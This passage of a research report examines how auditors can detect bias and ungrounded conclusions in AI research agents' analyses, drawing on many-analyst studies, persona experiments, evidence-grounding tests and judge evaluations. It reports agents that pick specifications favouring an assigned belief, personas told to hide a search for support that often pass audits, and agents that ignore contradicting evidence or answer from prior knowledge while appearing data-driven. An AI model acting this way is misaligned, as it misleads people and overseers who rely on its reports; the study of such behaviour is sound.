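Other tools are at an earlier stage. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. In their tests, it was more reliable than earlier versions at finding the intermediate quantities that a model uses in its reasoning but may not write down. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

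In a December 2026 update, Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of Anthropic's monitors for its production models. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also need access to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for several open models, but a department that had used a closed model would have to ask the provider to run the tools.

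## Can a record expose a biased choice of question or analysis?

The breakfast agent's trace is weak evidence of why it left out the 18 schools. An auditor can instead ask how much leaving them out changed the answer and whether other competent analysts would have done the same. To study such choices by human researchers, social scientists have given the same data to many teams.

### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

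In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. Every team had the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, with skin-tone ratings that two people had made from photographs. The teams' results were converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means the odds of a red card are the same at both ends of the skin-tone scale, and 2 means they are twice as high for players with the darkest skin as for those with the lightest.

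The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had to decide, for example, whether to adjust for a player's position or league, and how to allow for referees who give many red cards. Between them, they used 21 combinations of control variables. The teams' expertise, prior beliefs and ratings of each other's work did not readily explain the spread. Someone who read only one of the 29 reports might have found no fault in it, but would not have known how much the result depended on that team's choices.

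Prior beliefs seem to matter more on some questions than on others. Borjas and Breznau compared 42 teams that had used the same survey data to study whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report that it increased support, and teams that opposed it tended to report that it reduced support. Studies like this reveal little about how a belief influences a result because they usually collect only each team's final analysis, whereas agents can log every analysis they try.

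### Giving agents opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a stated belief was enough to bias an agent's analysis. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree:

- whether immigration weakens or strengthens public support for the welfare state
- whether drinking coffee is good or bad for people
- whether social media harms teenagers' mental health
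- whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influences body mass index

Each question had two opposing personas. For immigration, both were scientists, but one wanted much tougher laws and the other much looser ones. Both received the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and neither was told to reach a particular conclusion.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in ten rounds. In each round, an agent fitted ten specifications and logged the code, results and rationale for each. It could see all its earlier results when it planned the next round. After the tenth round, it chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. Twenty agents per persona produced 160 reports. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

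On immigration, the human teams and the agents estimated how much the probability of supporting government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the two human camps differed by 2.8 percentage points. The estimates of agents with opposing personas differed by 2.0 points, which is 72% of the human gap when calculated from unrounded figures. Opposing personas also produced diverging results on the other three questions.

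Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures across countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two personas still differed by 0.8 points. The gap also persisted when they used a different model and harness for the analysis, and when they fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration in advance.

### Reports that reviewers could not fault

An AI agent first checked each report's main analysis and repaired its statistical tests where necessary. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the analysis had an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. The comparisons above include only reports that passed.

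People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged a sample of 40 reports, with three reviewers per report. At least two of the three passed 31 of the reports (78%). But reviewers often disagreed, scoring 0.30 on an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and on average they passed 69% of the analyses they saw. The sample therefore supports the claim that most of the analyses were defensible, but not that experts would agree on which ones.

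The AI and human reviewers worked from a short summary of the chosen specification. It gave the outcome, countries, years, control variables and statistical method, much as a published paper would, but did not mention the other 99 specifications. The instructions also told reviewers that a choice different from their own was not a mistake. Under those rules, an agent that had picked the most favourable of 100 sound analyses should have passed.

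Requiring authors to share their code would not necessarily have helped. Each agent had to deliver a clean script that reproduced only its chosen result, with no comments and no code for the other models. The discarded specifications remained only in the files from earlier rounds.

### How the gap grew

Those files show when the bias entered. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. Their results diverged as they used earlier results to decide what to try next. The gap widened again at the end, when each agent tended to choose a finding closer to its assigned belief than its average tenth-round specification.

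On immigration, the result depended heavily on whether a specification used the stock of immigrants (their share of the population) or the flow (how many arrive). With other choices held constant, the odds of a positive estimate were about a ninth as high for specifications that used stocks, and about five times as high for those that used flows. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for agents with the pro-immigration persona as for those with the anti-immigration one. Both measures are defensible, so one agent's choice between them would not have looked suspicious.

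Two agents with opposing personas ran almost the same simple regression and got small, mostly negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded the estimates in its notes as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to adjust for stable differences between countries.

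The second agent's objection is statistically sound, and a reviewer might well have praised it. The adjustment did not favour the agent's side, since specifications that included it were somewhat more likely to give negative estimates. The bias was in which agent looked for a problem. An auditor could see this only by comparing the two logs, because each note is reasonable by itself.

The experiment shows that a log can reveal this kind of bias, but three features of its design limit how far the result applies to ordinary audits. Miao and colleagues planted the beliefs and began every round by telling the agents to "Recall your perspective on this research question." The harness also made each agent try 100 specifications and save them all, whereas the breakfast agent ran two. The reviewers never saw the logs, so the study did not test whether they would have noticed the bias there.

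### How unusual is the reported result?

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how extreme a reported result is among the results that other sound analyses of the same data would give. The more familiar p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis:

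m = 2 × min[P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)]

Here t is the reported result, and T is the result of a specification drawn at random from a set of sound ones. The formula doubles the smaller of the two tail probabilities, so an unusually low result counts as much as an unusually high one.

To estimate the m-value, an auditor needs a large set of sound specifications. Miao and colleagues collect one by a method they call the Agentic Bootstrap:

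1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data and log every specification they fit.
3. Other agents review the specifications and discard those with serious errors.
4. Software counts how many of the remaining results are at least as extreme as the reported one.

Suppose the education department did this with the breakfast data and got 2,000 sound specifications. If 60 of them gave an estimate of 1.8 points or more, the upper tail would be 60 ÷ 2,000 = 0.03, and the m-value would be twice that, 0.06. If 900 gave 0.6 points or more, the m-value of the agent's first estimate, 0.6, would be 2 × 900 ÷ 2,000 = 0.90. The department would learn that 0.6 was typical and that 1.8 was near the top of the range that reasonable analysts would find.

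For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications for about $100. Seventy-one per cent gave a negative estimate. The range containing the middle 95% of estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of survey respondents did. They also calculated m-values for 897 specifications reported by the human teams. If these had been typical draws from the agents' set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

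Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams, but it might also reflect differences between the teams' methods and the agents'. About 20% of the human specifications used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, and a result from one of those could be unusual even if nobody selected it. A low m-value also doesn't mean that a result is wrong. If most analysts use a poor measure and a few use a good one, the best estimate will be in the tail.

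The m-value also depends on which agents generate the comparison set. Agents with stronger beliefs would probably spread the results more widely, making an extreme claim look more ordinary. Changing the model seems to matter less. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with GPT-5.4, the ranking of the human results hardly changed (correlation of 0.93).

### An auditor with the full transcript

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents 4,946 times on three datasets, including the red-card data, and specified in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited each run using the complete transcript, including all tool calls and outputs, and passed 3,303 of them (67%). The runs that passed still produced widely different estimates and often led to different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis.

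Each agent had one of five personas. One was neutral, one was sceptical of the hypothesis and one thought it plausible. The other two were told to search for analyses that supported it, and the more extreme of these was also told not to mention that instruction in its report. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the sceptical persona and the most extreme one, depending on the dataset. Auditing reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

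| Persona | Runs that the auditor excluded |
|---|---|
| Thinks the hypothesis implausible | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Thinks the hypothesis plausible | 22% |
| Told to search for support | 53% |
| Told to search for support and hide the instruction | 57% |

The auditor caught many of the runs aimed at finding support, but passed 43% of those with an instruction to hide that aim. Some of these may have been sound analyses despite the instruction. Bertran and colleagues did not run the audit without transcripts, so we can't tell from their figures how much the transcripts helped. Luo and colleagues tested detection of selective reporting by AI scientist systems with and without logs and code, and found that including them doubled the share of cases their judge caught.

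Merely believing or doubting the hypothesis had only a modest effect in this experiment. Miao and colleagues found large gaps between personas, but almost none in the first round. The most likely explanation is that a belief has little effect on an agent's first analysis and more on its decisions about when to keep looking and which result to keep. If so, an auditor should worry more about bias in a long search than in a short one.

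Bias can also affect the verdict without changing the analysis. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a test on the immigration question in which a prompt told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis. Its estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. A specification log would contain little sign of this, so an auditor would have to compare each verdict with the estimate it was based on.

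### Choices that are in the code but not the report

All these comparisons require someone to know what the choices were. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes software that uses language models to find them. The software identifies the passages in each script that contain an analytic decision, then links each decision to any statement about it in the write-up. Balaji and colleagues applied it to 204 of the agent runs on the red-card question from Bertran and colleagues' experiment, and to the scripts of 19 human teams from the original study.

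Recall, the share of decisions in the code that are visible from the write-up alone, was about 0.64 for the agents' reports and 0.53 for the human ones. The silent share, the proportion of decisions that the write-up never states, was 7–9%.

More than a third of decisions were not visible in the agents' reports, but fewer than a tenth were silent. Vague wording could explain the difference. If a report mentions adjusting for "player characteristics" and the code adjusts for height, weight and position, software with access to both can link them, so the decision is not silent. But a reader with only the report can't tell which characteristics the analyst used.

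These figures do not establish that agents are more open than people. Only 19 human scripts were available, and the software recovered decisions from them less reliably. The silent share also roughly doubled when a different language model did the reading, and nobody has checked which model was more accurate.

A checklist of common choices would miss many of these decisions. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' choices into a fixed set of categories, but 60% of the most common decision points that ForkSCOPE found matched none of those categories. For instance, some agents switched off all software warnings, or searched through specifications in code they left out of the final script. A log of tool calls would still show that search.

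In the breakfast run, software that checks for discrepancies between code and prose could find the averaged zeros, because the report did not mention that decision. It would have no discrepancy to flag in the exclusion of the 18 schools, which the report disclosed.

### Listing the choices before any estimate exists

Writing down all the reasonable choices before anyone has seen a result can stop results from influencing the choice of analysis. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, built a system of agents that does this for published papers. One agent reproduces the paper's main estimate, then another studies the data and code and lists every analytic choice it can find, usually 138 to 266 options per paper. A separate agent marks each option as valid, questionable or invalid and fixes the statistical test. A script estimates the alternative specifications only after that,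 and another agent then reviews the code.

Gao and Xiao applied the system to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. The system reproduced every paper's main estimate. Across 1,755 specifications, the direction of the published effect usually held, but its statistical significance often did not. Depending on the paper and outcome, between 0% and 78% of specifications preserved both. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative. The papers mostly did not discuss the choices that could overturn their conclusions.

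The ten papers were not a random sample, and the percentages depend on which options the agents considered valid. A reader who thinks that only the published definition makes sense can disregard the 2%, but can still see from the list exactly which assumption the conclusion requires.

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) extends this approach to 324 finance papers, with stricter rules for the agents. Agents that rebuild or review the data may not estimate the effect under study, and no agent may read outside critiques of the paper. The breakfast agent had no such restriction, and it had the full-sample result of 0.6 available when it chose which schools to exclude.

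A long list of analyses can still have gaps. In a pilot, Gao and Xiao asked 150 agents to study trends in the trading of a large stock fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose about 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell about 4.6% a year. These are effectively different questions, and both are legitimate. However, all 150 agents fitted a linear trend, and none used year-to-year relative changes, as 58% of human teams had in a similar study. The wording of the task may have encouraged this.

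The choice of measure also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of agents running on Claude Sonnet used one type of measure, while every agent running on Claude Opus used another. Agreement among repeated runs of one model can therefore reflect that model's tendencies rather than a consensus. Having the agents review each other's work left the spread of their results almost unchanged. Showing them five highly rated reports reduced the spread within some groups of measures, but largely because the agents copied the examples.

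### A correction that the agents read but did not use

An agent may have the relevant fact and still not recognise that a choice depends on it. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce a 2022 study of old, metal-poor stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The study reported that these stars spread over about 2.7 kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is roughly 3,260 light years). The agents confirmed that the stars cluster towards the centre but could not consistently match that figure.

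The published method left three choices open: which stars to include, whether to exclude the region near the plane of the galaxy, and whether to correct the measured parallaxes. Astronomers calculate a star's distance from its parallax, the small apparent shift in its position as the Earth moves around the Sun. Wang and colleagues defined three options for the first choice and two for each of the others, giving 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. They specified all 12 before running any of them.

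Every combination ran successfully, and the results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one was close to 2.7, and it included the parallax correction. The agents had read the size of this correction, 0.02 milliarcseconds, in the original paper but failed to connect it to the later calculation.

The correction is small but matters for distant stars, whose parallaxes are also tiny. Distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond, so a star with a measured parallax of 0.125 would be 8 kiloparsecs away. Adding 0.02 to the parallax would reduce the distance to about 6.9 kiloparsecs. An experienced astronomer might have seen this at once, but the agents made the connection only after seeing in the twelve results how much the correction mattered.

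A log of one uncorrected run would have contained both the correction and a calculation that ignored it, with nothing connecting them. Matching the published number would not have proved that an agent understood the method either, because one of twelve reasonable combinations could match it by luck. This was one quantity in one paper, but the problem may be common. Wang and colleagues also examined 13 astronomy papers in *Nature* and found that 11 left open at least one choice that an independent agent would need to settle. They stress that this does not mean the papers are wrong.

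### One log or many runs

A single log is enough to show how a choice of analysis affected the result if the agent also tried the alternative and recorded what it found. The breakfast log contains both estimates, 0.6 and 1.8, so the department can see how the exclusion changed the result without knowing the agent's reason for it. If an agent has logged 100 specifications, an auditor can check where the reported result ranks among the 100 results. A single log can also show that an agent departed from a plan it wrote beforehand.

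That ranking would reveal bias in which specification the agent reported, but could miss bias in which ones it tried. An agent that tried mostly favourable specifications could report the median of them and appear to have chosen fairly. To detect this, the auditor needs runs by other agents that started from the same data with different beliefs or none. The auditor also needs such runs when the doubtful alternative was never run, as with the breakfast agent's before-and-after comparison, or when the agent's reason is sound but it might not have raised the same objection to a result it liked. Using several models reduces the risk that all the runs share a blind spot.

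The auditor also has to decide which specifications answer the question. The department wanted to know whether the programme raised attendance in all the schools that joined, including those that later left. Suppose 1,800 of its 2,000 specifications had dropped the 18 schools that left, as many analysts might, and their estimates centred on 1.8. The reported result would then have had an m-value close to 1, even though it described only the schools that stayed.

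## Can a record show that the conclusion follows from the data?

The breakfast report would be wrong to use the word "raised" whichever specification the department preferred, because head teachers chose whether their schools joined. Software could give readers a link from the word to the regression behind it, but the regression would still not support the causal claim.

Kosmos, an AI scientist from Edison Scientific, provides links of this kind throughout its reports. Each statement cites either a published paper or a notebook, a file that contains an analysis and its output. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe runs of up to 12 hours in which the system launches about 200 data-analysis and literature-search agents. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

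### Grading 102 statements

Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three Kosmos reports as supported or refuted. The paper gives the results as percentages, so the counts below are inferred from them.

| Type of statement | How the expert checked it | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the same dataset independently | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
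| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation | Judged whether the inference was reasonable, taking the reported results as correct | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

Interpretation was the weakest step, even though the experts did not penalize it for errors in the underlying results. The sample had only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Edison Scientific has since changed the design and now calls the older version "Legacy Kosmos", so the current system may do better.

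In one refuted data-analysis statement, Kosmos reported a strong correlation in a group of mice. The expert found only a weak one; Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the animals. An auditor could find this execution error by comparing the notebook with the data.

A refuted interpretation came from the same study, which compared mice whose brains had cooled with mice kept warm. The proportion of polyunsaturated fats in one class of membrane lipids was 0.3100 in the cooled mice and 0.2999 in the warm ones. The untreated mice were in between, at 0.3063, and did not differ significantly from either group. Kosmos interpreted the shift as a membrane change that could help the brain function in the cold. The expert objected that the change might be too small, and that the untreated mice counted against the idea. An auditor could trace all three numbers to a notebook, but the notebook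 doesn't show how large a shift must be to help the brain.

Kosmos also concluded from this dataset that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data contained only the level of each chemical at one time, which cannot show how fast a pathway is running. The error is similar to the one in the breakfast report, where the analysis also ran correctly on data that could not answer the question.

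The experts did not see the notebooks or papers that Kosmos had cited, so their grading measures how often the statements were right, not how often the cited sources supported them. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a reliable automated way to check whether a traceable claim is accurate. One of Kosmos's discovery narratives contains about 25 claims. If the sample's mix of claim types and error rates are typical, about five are interpretations, and two of those five are wrong.

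### Comparing a finding with random genes

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently tested whether Kosmos's findings were better than chance would produce. They examined three of its hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation, repeating each analysis with random genes from the same dataset in place of the ones Kosmos had named.

Kosmos proposed a score based on 12 genes to predict whether prostate cancer would return after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. Patients with higher scores did have more recurrences, with a p-value of 0.007. But 37% of random 12-gene scores had an effect at least as large, perhaps because many genes reflect how quickly tumour cells divide. The proposed score did rank patients by risk better than about 98% of random scores. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the result plausible but uncertain. A log containing the p-value would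 be accurate and would support the claim that the score predicts recurrence, but not the stronger claim that these 12 genes predict it better than other genes would.

Kosmos had also proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Across four cell lines, the correlation was −0.40, and 76% of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call this result false. "Unsupported" would be fairer, since a sample of only four cell lines could easily hide a real relationship.

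They count a third finding as a success. The activity of a gene called CDO1 predicted the strength of one radiation response across 16 breast cancer cell lines, with a correlation of 0.70 that only 0.39% of random genes matched. However, if Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a high correlation, it would probably find a gene in the top 0.5% whether or not that gene mattered. Retesting CDO1 on the same 16 cell lines cannot rule this out. A provenance log would be valuable here because it could show how many genes Kosmos tried before it chose CDO1.

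### Reading traces for ignored evidence

An auditor can also read the trace for signs that the agent disregarded its own results. Ríos-García and colleagues did this for 626 traces, a small part of their study's runs, and found ignored evidence in 68% of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled passages in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer. It then added links, for example from evidence to the judgement it informed, or from a hypothesis to its updated version. Software searched the resulting graphs for patterns, such as evidence with no link to any later reasoning, which counted as ignored. In 26% of traces, evidence against a hypothesis led the agent to revise it, and in 71% the agent never revised a belief.

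In one case, a chemist could find an agent's interpretation error from the trace alone. The agent was identifying an unknown molecule from its spectra. Its candidate, an isopropyl ester, should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, attributing the mismatch to errors in the simulation.

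The percentages are less reliable than the individual cases. A single unused result is enough for a trace to count as ignoring evidence, so an agent that runs more tests has more chances to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make more tool calls, ignored some evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for the open-weight model GPT-OSS. It also revised its beliefs after a refutation more often, in 41% of traces against 13%. (These figures come from the paper's table of results. The accompanying text gives different ones, which do not fit the overall averages.)

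The labelling may also have exaggerated the problem. Claude had instructions to leave out any link it was unsure about, and a missing link can make evidence look ignored when it was actually used. The human experts' agreement with Claude's labels and links does not show how many links Claude missed.

Even the paper's example of ignored evidence is debatable. The agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the correct one, then guessed structures one by one. But it later wrote that it was looking back at the list to focus on one type of molecule, so it made at least some use of the list. Agents may also have used results that they did not mention, as models did in the hint tests. The traces therefore show that agents sometimes disregard evidence, but they give only a rough idea of how often, and only for older models.

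### Two agents with the same record

A trace can show an agent running a suitable analysis, quoting the result and drawing the matching conclusion even if the agent reached that conclusion from what it already knew. Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that no evaluation of a single run can determine whether this happened. They call an answer grounded if it would have changed had the data supported something else.

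The proof works by imagining two agents:

1. Take the complete record of one run, including the data, every tool call and result, and the final answer.
2. Agent A produces exactly this record from these data, and would have given a different answer if the data had supported one.
3. Agent B also produces exactly this record from these data, but would have given the same answer whatever the data showed.
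4. An evaluator who sees only this run has identical information about A and B, and so must reach the same verdict on both.
5. A's answer is grounded and B's is not, so the verdict is wrong for one of them.

Zhao and colleagues' proof about incomplete logs has the same form, but a second log would not help here, because the missing fact is what the agent would have done in a run that never happened.

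The proof shows that agent B is possible, but not that it is common. An agent that quotes the right regression is more likely to have relied on it than one that never opened the data file. So although the proposition rules out certainty, a single record can still make it more or less probable that an answer is grounded.

If the data are available and the analysis is easy to repeat, an auditor can check the conclusion directly and doesn't need to know whether the agent grounded it in the data. Grounding matters when people want to trust the agent with a question whose answer nobody knows, since an agent that falls back on existing knowledge will tend to miss anything that contradicts that knowledge.

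### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

To test for grounding, Zhang and Li changed the data and ran the same agents again. They used questions from BAISBench, a multiple-choice benchmark based on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. They selected the 22 of its 193 questions that a single statistic could settle, then dropped four because the data did not support the official answer, which left 18.

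One question is which gene was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human hamstring tendon. The official answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li chose the statistic in advance. It is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. They recalculated it after every edit to confirm which answer the new data supported.

| Version of the data | What the researchers changed | Answer the data support |
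|---|---|---|
| Intact | Shuffled the cells and genes, and renamed the cell and donor labels | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Deleted PECAM1 | None |
| Reversed | Swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 |

On the original data, Claude Opus 5.5's record looked like careful analysis. The model noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the withdrawn version, but still chose it as "the only option left" and received full marks on the benchmark. The other three options are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent could reach the official answer by elimination without measuring PECAM1.

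Zhang and Li combine the results from the different versions in a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy:

EGA = P[ a(E) = c and ( a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W) ) and a(R) = c′ ]

Here E is the original data, W the withdrawn version and R the reversed version. The agent's answer on each is a(·), the official answer is c, and c′ is the answer that the reversed data support. The agent triggers flag(W) if it says the withdrawn data cannot settle the question. A run counts only if the agent gives the official answer on the original data, changes its answer or flags the gap on the withdrawn version, and gives the answer that the reversed data support on the reversed version.

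In the PECAM1 example, all 16 runs gave the right answer on the original data. The three runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged the withdrawn evidence and switched to PAX7 when the data were reversed. Two runs by GPT-5.6-Terra also switched to PAX7 but had not flagged the missing gene, which suggests they used elimination. The other 11 runs answered PECAM1 every time. Accuracy on this question was 100%, but evidence-grounded accuracy was 19% (3 of 16).

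Across all 18 questions, the Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. When the evidence was missing, they said so in only 35% of runs, and in most of those they still gave the official answer. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%. Random variation doesn't explain these results, because answers on the intact version matched answers on the original data as often as two runs on the original data matched each other.

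The agents also ranked differently on evidence-grounded accuracy. Haiku, the least accurate on the original data, scored highest at 56%, followed by Opus at 35% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 31%. With so few agents this may be chance, and Haiku gained partly by changing its answers without saying that evidence was missing. Still, a more accurate agent does not necessarily rely more on its data.

### Hiding the names of the genes

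The agents might have ignored the reversed data because they couldn't analyse them, or because they already knew the usual answer. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions and their data. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recognise the genes.

| Claude agents, ten questions | Real names | Coded names |
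|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed the reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

With the gene names hidden, the agents could not fall back on what they knew about the genes and nearly always followed the data, so they were evidently able to do the analysis. Hiding the names also removed other cues to meaning, so Zhang and Li treat competition from prior knowledge as an important explanation but not necessarily the only one. Hiding the names helped less when evidence was withdrawn, because agents could still check three coded genes and choose the fourth by elimination.

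Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, did the reverse, keeping the numerical evidence the same and changing the story around it. The scenarios came from medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting. Agents affirmed a proposition more readily when they already thought it likely. For some agents, the story also changed how long they searched and which specifications they chose. Yang points out that the prior beliefs behind these differences do not appear in the decision record.

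*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes another way to study this, using artificial universes in which otherwise matched evidence either agrees or conflicts with familiar science. In Takahara and Mizoguchi's test of an agent, all the hypotheses that the agent rated highly at the start survived, and existing beliefs may also help to explain why.

### When an agent has reason to distrust the data

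Sticking with the official answer is sometimes reasonable. PAX7 normally marks muscle stem cells, so an agent that found it in endothelial cells would have good reason to suspect a labelling mistake, and Zhang and Li had in fact swapped the values. The question's wording, which gene "was used" in the study, also invites an answer from memory. An evidence-grounded accuracy of 41% therefore doesn't mean the remaining answers were unreasonable.

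Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the official answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%). When agents challenged the data, they tended to challenge only the part that contradicted the expected answer. In one run, Sonnet found that RHO, a gene normally active in the eye's rod cells, was most active in the cones. It wrote that the RHO column looked mislabelled and answered "rods" from general knowledge. An auditor could use that record because it makes explicit that the answer did not come from the data.

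The answer format matters too. When Zhang and Li added an option to say that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never with intact data. Their credit for giving the official answer when evidence was withdrawn fell from 77% to 31%. Evidently, some agents had already recognised the gap but had no way to give it as their answer. The option helped much less with reversed data, which do support an answer.

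The agents' statements about their evidence were informative. When the data were reversed, 84% of runs that followed the data said the data fully supported their answer, compared with 13% of runs that kept the official answer. A run on reversed data that claimed full support therefore had about an 87% chance of having followed the data, up from 61% for runs in general. So a single run can provide considerable evidence of whether the agent followed the data. In an ordinary run, however, the data and the agent's existing beliefs often agree, and the agent can truthfully say that the data support its answer even if it would have given the same answer without them.

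### Judges with the old answer key

Zhang and Li also tested whether LLM judges would reward an agent for following the evidence. The judges, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, received the question, the official answer, the agent's final answer and a record of its work, with each message, tool call and output cut to its first 1,200 characters. The researchers did not tell the judges that they had edited some of the data.

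On the reversed data, a good judge should score an agent that follows the evidence above one that ignores it. Random scoring would do this with probability 0.5. The Opus judge did it with probability 0.12 and the GPT judge with probability 0.10, about as bad as the benchmark's automatic marking, at 0.11.

The judges marked answers against the old key. In the PECAM1 example, the key still listed PECAM1 after the swap, so an agent that correctly read the new data and answered PAX7 appeared wrong. The judges could have noticed from the record that the analysis supported PAX7, but their instructions led them to give the key more weight.

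Zhang and Li then gave the same judges the same condensed records with a new prompt. They told the judges to give a low score to any answer that the agent's own analysis didn't support, even if it matched the official answer. The probabilities rose to 0.83 for the Opus judge and 0.73 for the GPT judge, so the condensed records had contained useful evidence.

In one case, the researchers removed from the data all the cells from teeth with deep decay, then asked which gene was more active in deep decay. Agents in three harnesses noted that the cells were missing but still gave the official answer, based on the gene's known function. The Opus judge gave each agent 7 out of 10 under the original instructions and 3 out of 10 under the new ones. Across all runs with withdrawn evidence, however, the new instructions only partly solved the problem.

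### What a rerun needs from the record

A conclusion can follow from the data and still be wrong. On a synthetic problem about DNA folding, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 between cases and controls. When Zhang and Li swapped the two groups, its estimate changed to exactly −1.87. The agent had followed the data, but the true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so its estimates were too far off to pass either time.

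The education department would face a similar problem if it tested the breakfast agent this way, altering the spreadsheet so that attendance was lower in the schools that joined. If the agent still wrote "raised", it would clearly be relying on a belief that breakfasts help. But if it switched to "lowered", it would pass the test and repeat the original error, because the head teachers' choices could explain a difference in either direction.

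To test the causal claim, the department would have to change the fact it depends on. One version of the codebook could say that head teachers chose whether to join, and another that a lottery decided. A lottery would make "raised" much easier to justify, at least if the agent also kept the schools that left. An agent that used the word with equal confidence in both versions would be ignoring how schools joined.

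These tests require a record complete enough to repeat the run with one thing changed. The record needs the original data files, because a fingerprint can only confirm that a file is unchanged. It also needs the exact question and instructions, the model version and settings, the harness and its tools, and a list of anything else the agent could consult, such as the web or saved memories. The auditor must decide in advance which result would support which conclusion, and repeat each version of the run several times to separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation.

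The edited files must contain no clues that they were changed. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file. Some files also contained precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original result. Zhang and Li therefore removed the summaries and used the same software to write every version, including the original.

The runs on the original data typically took about half a minute, so repeating them was easy. Repeating a 12-hour Kosmos run many times would take far more time and compute. An auditor might instead restart such a run shortly before the agent writes its conclusion, with one result reversed and everything that depends on it recalculated. Ríos-García and colleagues have shown that restarting partway is feasible by replaying the recorded messages and tool calls from the start of earlier runs and then letting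 an agent continue from that point. An auditor would need the full text of the agent's prompt at the restart point, because a condensed record like the one the judges read would leave too much out.

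## Can reviewers read these records correctly?

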